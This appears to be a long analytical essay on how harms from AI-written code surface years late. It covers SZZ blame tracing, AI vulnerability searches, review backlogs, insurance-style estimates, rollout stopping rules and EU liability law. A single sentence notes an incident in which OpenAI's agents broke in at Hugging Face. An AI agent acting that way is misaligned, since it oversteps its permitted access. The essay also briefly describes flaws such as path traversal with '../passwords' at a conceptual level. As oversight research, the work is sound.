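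Labels can also change more than once, so the trainer should keep the old ones. Anthropic does this in a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the record behind each entry includes the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and separate severity ratings from Claude and an outside security firm. If a finding turns out to be a duplicate or a mistake, Anthropic keeps the entry and notes the change. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others.

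A model that predicts harm is simple to retrain, because the corrected label pushes its prediction for that case in the opposite direction. Retraining the assistant itself is harder, because the original reward shaped a policy that the developer has since replaced, and correcting the logged reward doesn't undo that effect. The trainer can instead use the corrected records to improve the harm predictor, or train the reward model to prefer the repaired code to the flawed original.

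### How SZZ finds the change to blame

The standard way to find the action behind a software flaw is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It lists the lines that the fix deleted or replaced, uses git blame to find the commit that last changed each one, and labels those commits as the cause. Alexopoulos and colleagues traced flaws in a similar way to estimate their average lifetime.

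Suppose the line that opens a customer's file has this history:

| Date | Change | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The assistant writes the upload page | `open(folder + name)` |
| June 2027 | A programmer renames a variable | `open(base + name)` |
| May 2030 | A programmer fixes the flaw | `open(safe_path(base, name))` |

The flaw lets a stranger reach files outside the intended folder by typing a name such as `../passwords`. Without the renaming in 2027, SZZ would correctly trace the replaced line to the assistant's change. Instead, it stops at the renaming, so it labels that harmless change as harmful and leaves the assistant's flawed change labelled as harmless.

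The programmer might instead have left the line alone and added a new one above it that rejects any name containing two dots. SZZ would then find no commit to blame, because the fix removed no line for it to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) calls such cases ghosts. *AgentSZZ* (2026) reports that in Linux kernel data, 17.5% of bug fixes involve a ghost, and in another 7.2% the bug began in a different file from the one repaired. Git blame therefore can't trace the bug to its origin in nearly a quarter of the fixes.

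*MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Apache Syncope, a program for managing user accounts. Syncope kept a list of private fields that nobody should be able to search by, but the list left out the answers to security questions. The fix changed eight blocks of code in five files, but only one line mattered. A later version of SZZ, designed for vulnerabilities, traced that line back through several edits. It stopped at a commit that had lengthened the list, because the line looked too different before that commit. The original mistake was in an older commit, which had created the list without the missing fields.

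Sometimes more than one past action can reasonably be labelled as the cause of a harm. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had a flaw that began as a harmless bug in 2003 and became exploitable when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Both changes could be useful to a trainer who wants the assistant to avoid such flaws, but a record that allows only one cause has to omit one of them.

### How often the blame is wrong

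Researchers usually score these tools with F1, which combines precision (the share of blamed commits that caused the bug) and recall (the share of bug-causing commits that the tool finds). A perfect tool scores 1. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested several tools on 200 Linux fixes for which the kernel's developers had named the cause. The 2005 algorithm scored 0.54 and the best method from 2025 scored 0.64.

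Their own method scored 0.81. An AI agent receives the fix and the history of every file the fix changed, and has to identify the commit that introduced the bug. The agent picks a short piece of text, typically about 20 characters, and searches the history for it. This works even when a fix only adds lines. In one case, the fix added a check around a function, and the agent searched for the function's name to find the commit that had introduced it.

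The agent was right on 87 of 100 newer fixes, all published after the model's training data ended. In four of its 13 failures, the bug had begun in a file that the agent never searched. In three others, Risse and Böhme doubted the developers' answer.

Results vary widely between datasets. Cao and colleagues report that, on security flaws, the original algorithm scored 0.68 for C and C++ programs, but 0.57 and 0.13 on two sets of Java programs. Their own group of AI agents scored 0.74 for the C and C++ programs, and 0.58 and 0.38 on the Java sets.

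These tests may also be easier than ordinary use. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) takes its reference data from fixes in which developers had named the commit that introduced the bug, as do the Linux data. Developers are probably more likely to name a cause when it is easy to find.

For the coding assistant, people will have found about 126 of the 200 flaws after four years. If the Linux error rates apply, and every blamed commit is one of the assistant's 10,000 changes, relabelling gives:

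| Method | Flawed changes correctly relabelled | Safe changes wrongly blamed | Flawed changes still marked harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Original SZZ | 76 | 79 | 124 |
| Risse and Böhme's agent | 102 | 22 | 98 |

More than half of the new harm labels from the original algorithm are wrong. The errors are also systematic, because SZZ tends to attribute a bug to whoever last tidied the code. An assistant trained on those labels could learn to avoid changing old code, even when it needs repair.

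### Noise in vulnerability datasets

The datasets developers use to train harm scorers contain similar errors. Many label a function (a named block of code) as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But programmers often rename variables, add tests and tidy up code in the same commit, so the dataset also labels every function those edits touched as vulnerable.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem and introduced a cleaner dataset called PrimeVul. Manual checks of samples had found that only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a popular dataset, were correct, compared with about 52% in CVEFixes and 60% in DiverseVul. PrimeVul keeps a function only if the fix changed no other function, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. Labels were 86% correct under the first rule and 92% correct under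 the second.

Noisy data can also make a weak detector look good. One model with seven billion parameters had an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul and 0.03 on PrimeVul. PrimeVul also removed duplicates and separated its training and test data by date, so wrong labels explain only part of the drop.

Better labels are not enough if the record leaves out context. Risse, Liu and Böhme argue in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025) that people can almost never tell whether a function is vulnerable from the function alone, because the answer depends on the code that calls it. For example, opening a file by name is dangerous if a stranger chooses the name but harmless if the program does. A relabelled record therefore needs to include the surrounding code, or the model may learn that opening files is always bad.

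### Searching old code with a stronger model

Instead of waiting for reports, a developer can run each new, stronger model over old code and relabel whatever it finds. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers put a program in an isolated container and prompt the model to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model starts from a different file, beginning with the files the model rates most likely to have interesting bugs. It reads the code, runs the program to test for possible bugs, and, if it finds a vulnerability, writes a report with a working attack.

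The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets one computer report to another which parts of a message have arrived. The code checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. An attacker could crash the machine by sending a starting number far outside the expected range, which made a calculation overflow. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings.

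Mosk (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026) measured the effect of such searches at a larger scale. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk compared 13 of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. He counted the vulnerabilities each firm disclosed in the six months before the launch and the six months beginning with it, to estimate how much more disclosures grew in the first group.

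The firms with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if their disclosures had changed in line with the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra per firm each month on top of the usual 29. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison hardly changed the result, and repeating the analysis with a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect. Disclosures of flaws present in an unusually large number of releases rose by about 80%, which suggests that many of the newly disclosed flaws were old.

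The strongest evidence that the firms found new flaws, and did not just publish old reports, is the rise in flaws they discovered internally. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about four of these a month to 32 a month after it got the model. However, reports from outsiders without access also tripled, so flaws found with the model don't account for the whole increase.

Anthropic chose the firms, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese firms, which also follow stricter disclosure rules. When Mosk compared Anthropic's chosen firms with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and one of the study's two statistical tests could not rule out zero. That comparison covers only the first two months because it had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave more organisations access. The study counts disclosures, which can rise because a firm publishes more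 of what it knows. The Chinese firms had other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of access to this model, not of AI in general.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its figures. Mosk cites British and American government tests in which the model did far better than others at carrying out attacks, but those tests don't establish how much better it is at finding flaws in real programs. For relabelling, though, the important fact is that somebody found so many old flaws so quickly.

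### When checking becomes the bottleneck

A finding is only a suspicion until somebody confirms it, so the label delay has two parts:

$$\text{label delay} = \text{time to find the flaw} + \text{time to check it}$$

AI has cut the first part sharply, and the second has grown in some places. Segal and colleagues measured how long security advisories waited for GitHub's review after a software project published them. The median wait was 0.4 days for advisories that entered GitHub's main database in January 2026, 5.7 days for those that entered in May, 29.3 in July and 41.4 in September. These figures leave out advisories that were still waiting when the researchers collected their data in late September.

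Segal and colleagues could not establish the cause of the delay from dates alone, but GitHub attributes it to volume. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Reviewers approved a record 1,560 advisories in May but still fell behind. Some reports take minutes to check, but others omit which versions have the flaw, so the reviewer has to work it out from old commits and release notes. Relabelling requires much the same work.

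Anthropic's own findings have piled up too. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws that its models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the project, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| The project fixed it | 629 |

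Apart from the 3,225 findings that went to projects without outside review, about 28,000 were still waiting. At the firms' pace that year, clearing them would take more than four years, about as long as people used to take to find the average flaw. The firms have probably sped up since they started, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how a faster search can move the delay to a later stage without shortening it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to send them flaws more slowly.

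The bottleneck does not affect every organization. Mosk found no evidence that the Glasswing firms took longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported to them, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these firms are some of the world's richest companies, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. The result also covers only flaws that the firms had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

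The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they looked at the most serious ones first, and the rest may be less reliable. If the rate held for all of them, a trainer could use findings as labels without waiting for the queue, and the labels would be cleaner than those in most public datasets. The firms also count a bug as confirmed even if the project doesn't intend to fix it. For example, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, received five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability.

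The severity of findings is even less certain. Garrity reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the projects' maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. A trainer who set penalties by Claude's ratings would punish many minor flaws as if they were serious. Training on unchecked findings also carries the same risks as training on any learned harm score.

### Community Notes as late labels

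Community Notes on X is the closest thing to a public record of confirmed harms from misinformation. Users propose notes, and a note appears only after enough people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes and found that more than 90% had never appeared. Notes that appeared in 2025 took 14 days on average, down from more than 100 in 2022.

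Most of a post's spread is over by then. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note. They estimated that a note cut reposts by 46.1% once it appeared, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life. If $s$ is the share of reposts that would have come after the note, then

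$$0.461 \times s = 0.116$$

and $s$ is about 25%. Roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened.

That delay matters much less to a trainer than to readers, because two weeks is short compared with four years. The trainer's problem is the 90% of notes that stay hidden. A note may stay hidden because it is wrong, because too few people rated it, or because the raters never agreed. Treating every post without a visible note as accurate would create many false negatives, probably most of all on divisive subjects. The record needs a third value, "unresolved", for posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

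The notes also apply only to posts, so a chatbot's private answers never receive one. A developer would have to search old conversations for claims that a note later corrected, then check whether the chatbot had repeated each claim or warned against it.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who review an old action already know how it turned out, and hindsight bias makes that outcome seem more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told that the war had ended differently also rated the outcome they were given as more likely than the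 uninformed group did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when the reviewer knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a surgeon who offers a heart patient an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Readers who were told that the patient survived rated the decision more highly than those who were told that he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. When asked, people said that the outcome should not affect their rating.

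Hindsight can mislead a reviewer who opens the upload page after a theft. The reviewer will probably find the hole obvious and conclude that the assistant should have seen it too. In the OpenBSD search, for example, the run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed.

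The remedy is to judge an action by what was knowable when the system took it. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the result did not work, so the developer has to hide the result from reviewers. Reviewers can read the request, the code and the security advice of the time, mixed with similar cases that ended well, without knowing which cases ended badly. This requires logging what the assistant could see as well as what it did. Simulated hindsight deliberately shows evaluators the outcome. This helps them judge whether an answer served the user, but makes it harder to judge whether the system chose sensibly.

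### Labels for blame and labels for prediction

Hiding the outcome would be a mistake when training a model to predict harm. Suppose a lender approves 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and worth making at that risk, and five borrowers default. To learn the 5% risk, a model that predicts default needs to see the five bad outcomes and the 95 good ones. But a reviewer judging the decisions should give all 100 the same mark, since they were equally sound.

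Mixing up the two kinds of label causes errors in both directions. If the trainer removes the five defaults because nobody was to blame for them, the model learns that such loans carry no risk. If investigators open only the five files that ended badly and the trainer penalises those approvals, the policy learns to refuse good borrowers. This second error comes from looking only at the failures. Training on all the outcomes can still produce a good policy, because the profit from the 95 good loans outweighs the losses on the other five.

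Data for training a model to predict harm should label the OpenBSD flaw as harmful, because the code could crash a computer and the model should learn to recognise the pattern. The programmer who wrote it in 1998 is much harder to blame. The standard for blame also rises over time, so an assistant that repeats the mistake has less excuse once a developer can easily check new code for it. A record therefore needs separate fields for whether harm occurred and whether the action was reasonable at the time, with the date of each judgement.

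### Retraining repairs what people have looked at

Retrospective labels come from harms that somebody found and investigated, and the searches that follow look for more of the same. Take the assistant whose 200 flaws are split evenly between web pages, where people find half of them, and encryption code, where they find 5%. The developer relabels the 55 known flaws and retrains. The 50 web examples teach the new version to avoid most web flaws, while the five encryption examples are too few to teach it anything:

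| | Web flaws | Encryption flaws | All flaws | Flaws people find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 100 | 200 | 55 |
| After retraining | 20 | 100 | 120 | 15 |

Recorded harms fall by 73%, but actual harms fall by 40%. The developer can truthfully report that it investigated every known failure and fixed the cause, but five-sixths of the remaining flaws are now in the code where people rarely find them.

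Stronger search tools narrow this gap but don't close it, because they also search some places before others. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a crash makes them easy to confirm, and started with the files the model rated most promising. Mosk's results are more encouraging about the focus on easily confirmed errors, since flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as the rest. But human attention also shifted after the launch. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

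Counts of known harms therefore change when people look somewhere new, even if the software stays the same. An overseer who read the Glasswing firms' disclosures as a measure of danger would have concluded that their products became twice as risky in 2026, when the firms were finding and fixing old flaws. With the retrained assistant, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and take a falling count as a sign of improvement, because everyone hoped the count would fall. Only a random audit would show whether the assistant's encryption code has improved.

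## Overseeing a system before its harms are known

Someone has to decide whether to release a system before there are audits or corrected labels to show what it has done. By the time most of that evidence arrives, the developer has usually moved on to another model.

### Models last months and flaws last years

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of specifications, gives that model's release date as 9 June 2026 and already lists it as "legacy". Two successors followed within six months. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a planned life of exactly one year, according to Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and set its retirement for January 2026, according to *Model deprecations*. The last column below applies the coding assistant's four-year average delay to changes each model made on its first day.

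| Model | What happened | Time since release | Flaws found by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Two newer versions came out | Under 6 months | At most 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Planned retirement | 1 year | 22% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retirement | About 22 months | 37% |

What people learn about one model applies only partly to the next. The kinds of mistakes models make seem to carry over best. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave the same requests for automation scripts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and had Claude Code review the results. Claude Code found 17 kinds of vulnerability. Fourteen appeared in code from at least two models, and nine in code from all three. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends more on the type of task than on the model.

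Flaw rates carry over less well from one model to the next. *Broken by Default* (2026) compares seven models on the same 500 prompts. GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 62.4% of them and the later GPT-4.1 for 54.0%. Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B (60.6% against 58.4%), though that gap could be chance. These models are all old now, and the prompts included tasks such as memory allocation where flaws are common, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. But an overseer who used the older model's rate to predict the newer one's would have been wrong by about eight points for GPT and about right for Llama, with no way to know in advance which to expect.

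Neither study measured how long the flaws take to surface. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating the tests for security-critical tasks whenever the underlying model changes, because an update can make a previously safe way of working unsafe. Repeated tests help only with flaws that are detectable at the time of testing.

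### How insurers count claims that nobody has made

Insurers have long dealt with this problem. A surgeon's mistake this year may lead to a claim in four years, but the insurer has to decide now how much money to set aside. The standard way to estimate these "incurred but not reported" losses is the chain ladder. It resembles the delay correction for single actions, but it works on whole groups and takes the delay pattern from older groups instead of a formula.

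Suppose a developer has released three versions of the coding assistant, a year apart, and each made 10,000 changes at launch. The table shows how many flaws people had found by the end of each year. The numbers in italics are estimates.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, three years old | 44 | 79 | 106 |
| Version 2, two years old | 53 | 94 | *126* |
| Version 3, one year old | 33 | *59* | *79* |

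To fill in the gaps, the developer works out how much the totals usually grow from one year to the next:

$$f_1 = \frac{79 + 94}{44 + 53} = 1.78 \qquad f_2 = \frac{106}{79} = 1.34$$

Version 3 should therefore have 33 × 1.78 × 1.34 = 79 known flaws by the end of its third year. People have found 233 flaws across the three versions, and the estimate for all three at that age is 311, so about 78 are still to be found.

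Even that total is far too low, because the table stops at the age of the oldest version. To account for later claims, insurers multiply by a further "tail factor", estimated from older business or a fitted curve. With the four-year exponential curve, 53% of flaws surface within three years, so the tail factor is 1.9 and the total rises to about 590. Nearly half of that total comes from the tail factor, which can't be calculated from the table.

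The method assumes that each new version's harms will surface at the same pace as those of earlier versions. If version 3 writes flaws that take eight years to surface on average, its 33 known flaws imply a total of about 280, while the chain ladder with its tail factor gives 150.

The opposite error occurs when people start searching harder for flaws. Suppose better search tools had doubled the number of flaws found in the latest year for every version. The developer would see 66 flaws for version 3, and both growth factors would also rise. The chain ladder would then predict 245 flaws by year three, although version 3 has only 150. AI-led searches of old code may already be having this effect on real records.

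An entirely new kind of harm is the hardest case. If nobody has reported any in the first year, the estimate is zero multiplied by the growth factors, which is zero. Insurers get round this with the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which starts from an expected total:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{reported} + \text{expected total} \times \text{share not yet reported}$$

If the developer expects 200 flaws and 78% of them should still be hidden after a year, then a year without reports gives an estimate of 156 hidden flaws. That estimate is more sensible than zero, but it depends mostly on the developer's initial guess of 200. Random audits are a better basis for that guess than the developer's confidence in the new model.

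### What a developer can do at release

A staged rollout gives the system to a small group first. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its most capable models. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, the company offered Claude Mythos 5 privately to its Project Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, such as sending some risky requests to an older model.

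A small first stage limits how many people a slow harm can reach, but it probably won't reveal the harm. Suppose the first stage covers 500 of the coding assistant's changes, and ten of them have a flaw. There is a 55% chance that nobody will have found any of those flaws after 90 days. Early users may also differ from later ones, since a large company with its own security team will catch mistakes that a hobbyist would publish. A small first stage also makes everyone else wait for the system's benefits. Firms outside Project Glasswing, for example, went without the help in finding flaws that Mythos Preview gave the partners.

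Holdout groups can measure slow effects if they last long enough, as in Facebook's two-year test of its quality filters. This is difficult for AI models because the old version has to stay in service. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It preserves the models' weights, so it could bring one back, and paying subscribers can still use Claude 3 Opus. But the subscribers who use it chose the old model, so comparing them with everyone else would not be a fair test. A real holdout would also deny its members any improvements for years, including safer code if the new version writes it.

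#### Records tied to model versions

A holdout and a chain ladder both require the developer to know which model version produced each output. The Executive Brief reports that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days for certain organisations. That is long enough to investigate an attack in progress, but if flaws take four years on average to surface, only 2% will surface within 30 days. Keeping all prompts and outputs for ten years would be expensive and put users' private conversations at risk. A smaller record would hold only the model version, the date and the type of request, and stay with the code.

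Jha and colleagues propose building a public reporting scheme on records like these. The CVE catalogue lists vulnerabilities by software product. If a model tends to make the same mistake whenever people ask for a file-upload page, the flaw may appear in thousands of unrelated programs, and each would need its own entry. Under the proposed scheme, an advisory would name the model version and the type of prompt. The model's developer would fix the model, and maintainers could find the affected programs using the records and tools that recognise copied code even after it has been edited.

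Kahn and Hastings's results support listing flaws by type of request, since most kinds of flaw appeared in more than one model. But an advisory would show attackers what to look for in code that nobody has repaired yet. Somebody would also have to check each report, and GitHub's reviewers were already about six weeks behind in September 2026. If the developer has retired the model, outsiders can't reproduce the flaw.

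#### Actions that nobody can undo

A developer who can't predict a harm can at least keep it repairable. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding tools. At the middle levels, a person approves each set of changes or each risky command, and many current tools can work this way. At the top two levels the agent works without that approval, so insecure code can reach the public before anyone has read it.

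They recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, so that an agent fixing a failed test can't also alter the system that publishes the program. They also suggest passwords that expire after each operation. Such designs exist, but Jha and colleagues note that nobody has tested how well they work in real software projects. Strict limits block useful work, and people who must approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. Some harms also can't be reversed. For example, a maintainer can replace a flawed upload page but can't recover the files that strangers have already copied.

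#### Stopping rules

People usually withdraw a product because of harm they can already see, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the CAST heart trial. When harms are slow to appear, a stopping rule has to include an estimate of unreported harm.

Suppose the rule is to pause the rollout unless the overseer can be 95% confident that the 10,000 changes contain fewer than 100 flaws. With the four-year curve, it works out as follows:

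| Review after | Most reports allowed | Chance that a version with 50 flaws passes | Chance that a version with 100 flaws passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 year | 14 | 85% | 5% |

At 90 days the rule would pause four out of five versions that have only half the permitted number of flaws. After a year it would pause far fewer good versions, but by then the developer may have replaced them. Like every delay correction, the rule can also miss flaws that surface more slowly than expected. If a new version's flaws take eight years to surface, a version with 100 flaws passes the one-year review about 79% of the time.

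### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

The EU AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. Suppliers of high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring but not ordinary coding assistants, must follow a written plan for monitoring each system after its release. They must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or major property damage. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reports and says the duty begins in August 2026.

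In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using a credit-scoring system from 2026 without these duties during the years when borrowers default.

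The reporting duty also depends on someone connecting the incident to the system. A company has to report once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident at the latest. The duty doesn't cover a hidden flaw that has hurt nobody, because that is not an incident, and a theft never leads to a report if nobody traces it to an AI system.

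Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law covered that incident but may not cover future ones.

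The Cyber Resilience Act may be the more relevant law for software flaws. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but these reports also leave out flaws that nobody has found.

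The July amendments gave the EU's AI Office the power to order a company it supervises to keep any data and documents needed to check whether the company is complying. This power is useful when harms show up late because it could preserve version records that the developer would otherwise delete.

### What the new liability rules cover

A law that makes companies pay for harm could in principle supply the penalty that training misses. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products first put on the market after 8 December 2026 and covers software, except free open-source software developed outside a business. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

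EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Models already on sale generally stay under the old rules.

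Compensation covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Many of the harms in the running cases aren't covered. If strangers copy customers' files without altering them, no data has been lost or corrupted, so the customers would have to rely on data protection law. A borrower who is refused a loan has lost only an opportunity, which isn't covered either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for a customer, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with its clients.

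#### Proving the cause

The directive's main help with untraceable harm is a set of presumptions, which the company can try to disprove:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
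| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

EU courts had already moved in this direction. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A similar argument might work against a model version with an unusually high flaw rate, if the version records exist. It would still be unclear whether the injured person should sue the assistant's developer or the company that sold the program the assistant helped to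 write.

#### Time limits

An injured person has three years to sue after they learn, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury stays hidden. Under the four-year curve, about 16 of the coding assistant's 200 flaws would surface after the ten-year limit. The extension covers only personal injury, so it doesn't help someone who loses photographs to a flaw that surfaces late.

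A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. That control lasts as long as the company can supply updates. If a new model makes an old flaw discoverable during that time, the defence weakens, which gives companies a reason to search old code. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

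### Whether liability restores the missing penalty

The company's expected bill for a harm of size $H$ is

$$P(\text{somebody notices}) \times P(\text{a claim succeeds, once noticed}) \times H$$

The new presumptions raise the chance that a claim succeeds, but not the chance that people notice the harm. Suppose people notice half of all harms and win compensation for half of those. For a harm of 100 points, the expected damages are 25. If the presumptions raise the success rate to 80%, the expected damages rise to 40. Even if every claim succeeded, they would be only 50, because people don't sue over harms they haven't noticed. Economists usually recommend dividing the damages by the chance of having to pay them, as a trainer can divide a penalty by its detection probability. The directive provides compensation for the loss without this adjustment.

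Liability may also discourage developers from keeping the records needed to prove claims against them. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it has, but a company that never logged its model versions has no version records to withhold. Unless developers are required to keep such records, those who expect lawsuits could benefit from keeping fewer.

A court judgment also comes years after training and does not directly change the model. Liability can improve a model only if the developer expects to be held liable and responds in advance with audits, safer training or a slower release. That seems realistic for harms that victims notice and courts can link to a product, such as a program that deletes people's files. Liability adds almost nothing to the training signal for harms that nobody notices.

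The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, another member of the Parliament, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

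### The case for waiting and the case against

Waiting for good evidence takes so long that it can amount to a ban. After four years, people would have found only 63% of the coding assistant's flaws, and few customers would still want that version. In the meantime they would use something else, which would have flaws too. Anyone who stayed with GPT-4o while waiting for long-term evidence about GPT-4.1 would have been using the model that wrote vulnerable code more often. Delay also harms people who are hard to identify, such as the owners of programs whose flaws a better model would have found.

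In the earlier example, each change brings 5 points of benefit and has a 2% chance of causing 100 points of harm, so it is worth 3 points on average. Holding back 10,000 such changes gives up 30,000 points. If the true flaw rate is 6%, each change loses 1 point on average, and releasing all 10,000 loses 10,000 points. Someone who weighs only the expected points should release the assistant unless they think the chance of the higher rate is above 75%.

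The objection is that this sum combines different people's gains and losses. The customer and the developer share the 5 points, while much of the harm falls on people whose data is in the finished program. Unlike participants in a drug trial, who give consent, these people didn't choose the assistant and may not know that it exists. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member quoted by Stanciuc, compares AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people would expect the manufacturer to pay.

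Compensation could partly reconcile the two positions, because a developer who paid for all the harm would release the assistant only if the benefits were larger. At a flaw rate of 2%, the harm averages 2 points per change. If only a quarter of it leads to a successful claim, the developer pays for 0.5 points per change and other people bear the other 1.5, or 15,000 points over the 10,000 changes. From the first day of a release, the developer could set money aside for harm it expects but can't yet see, as an insurer would. It could spend that money on audits and free repairs, since many of the people harmed will never know to make a claim.
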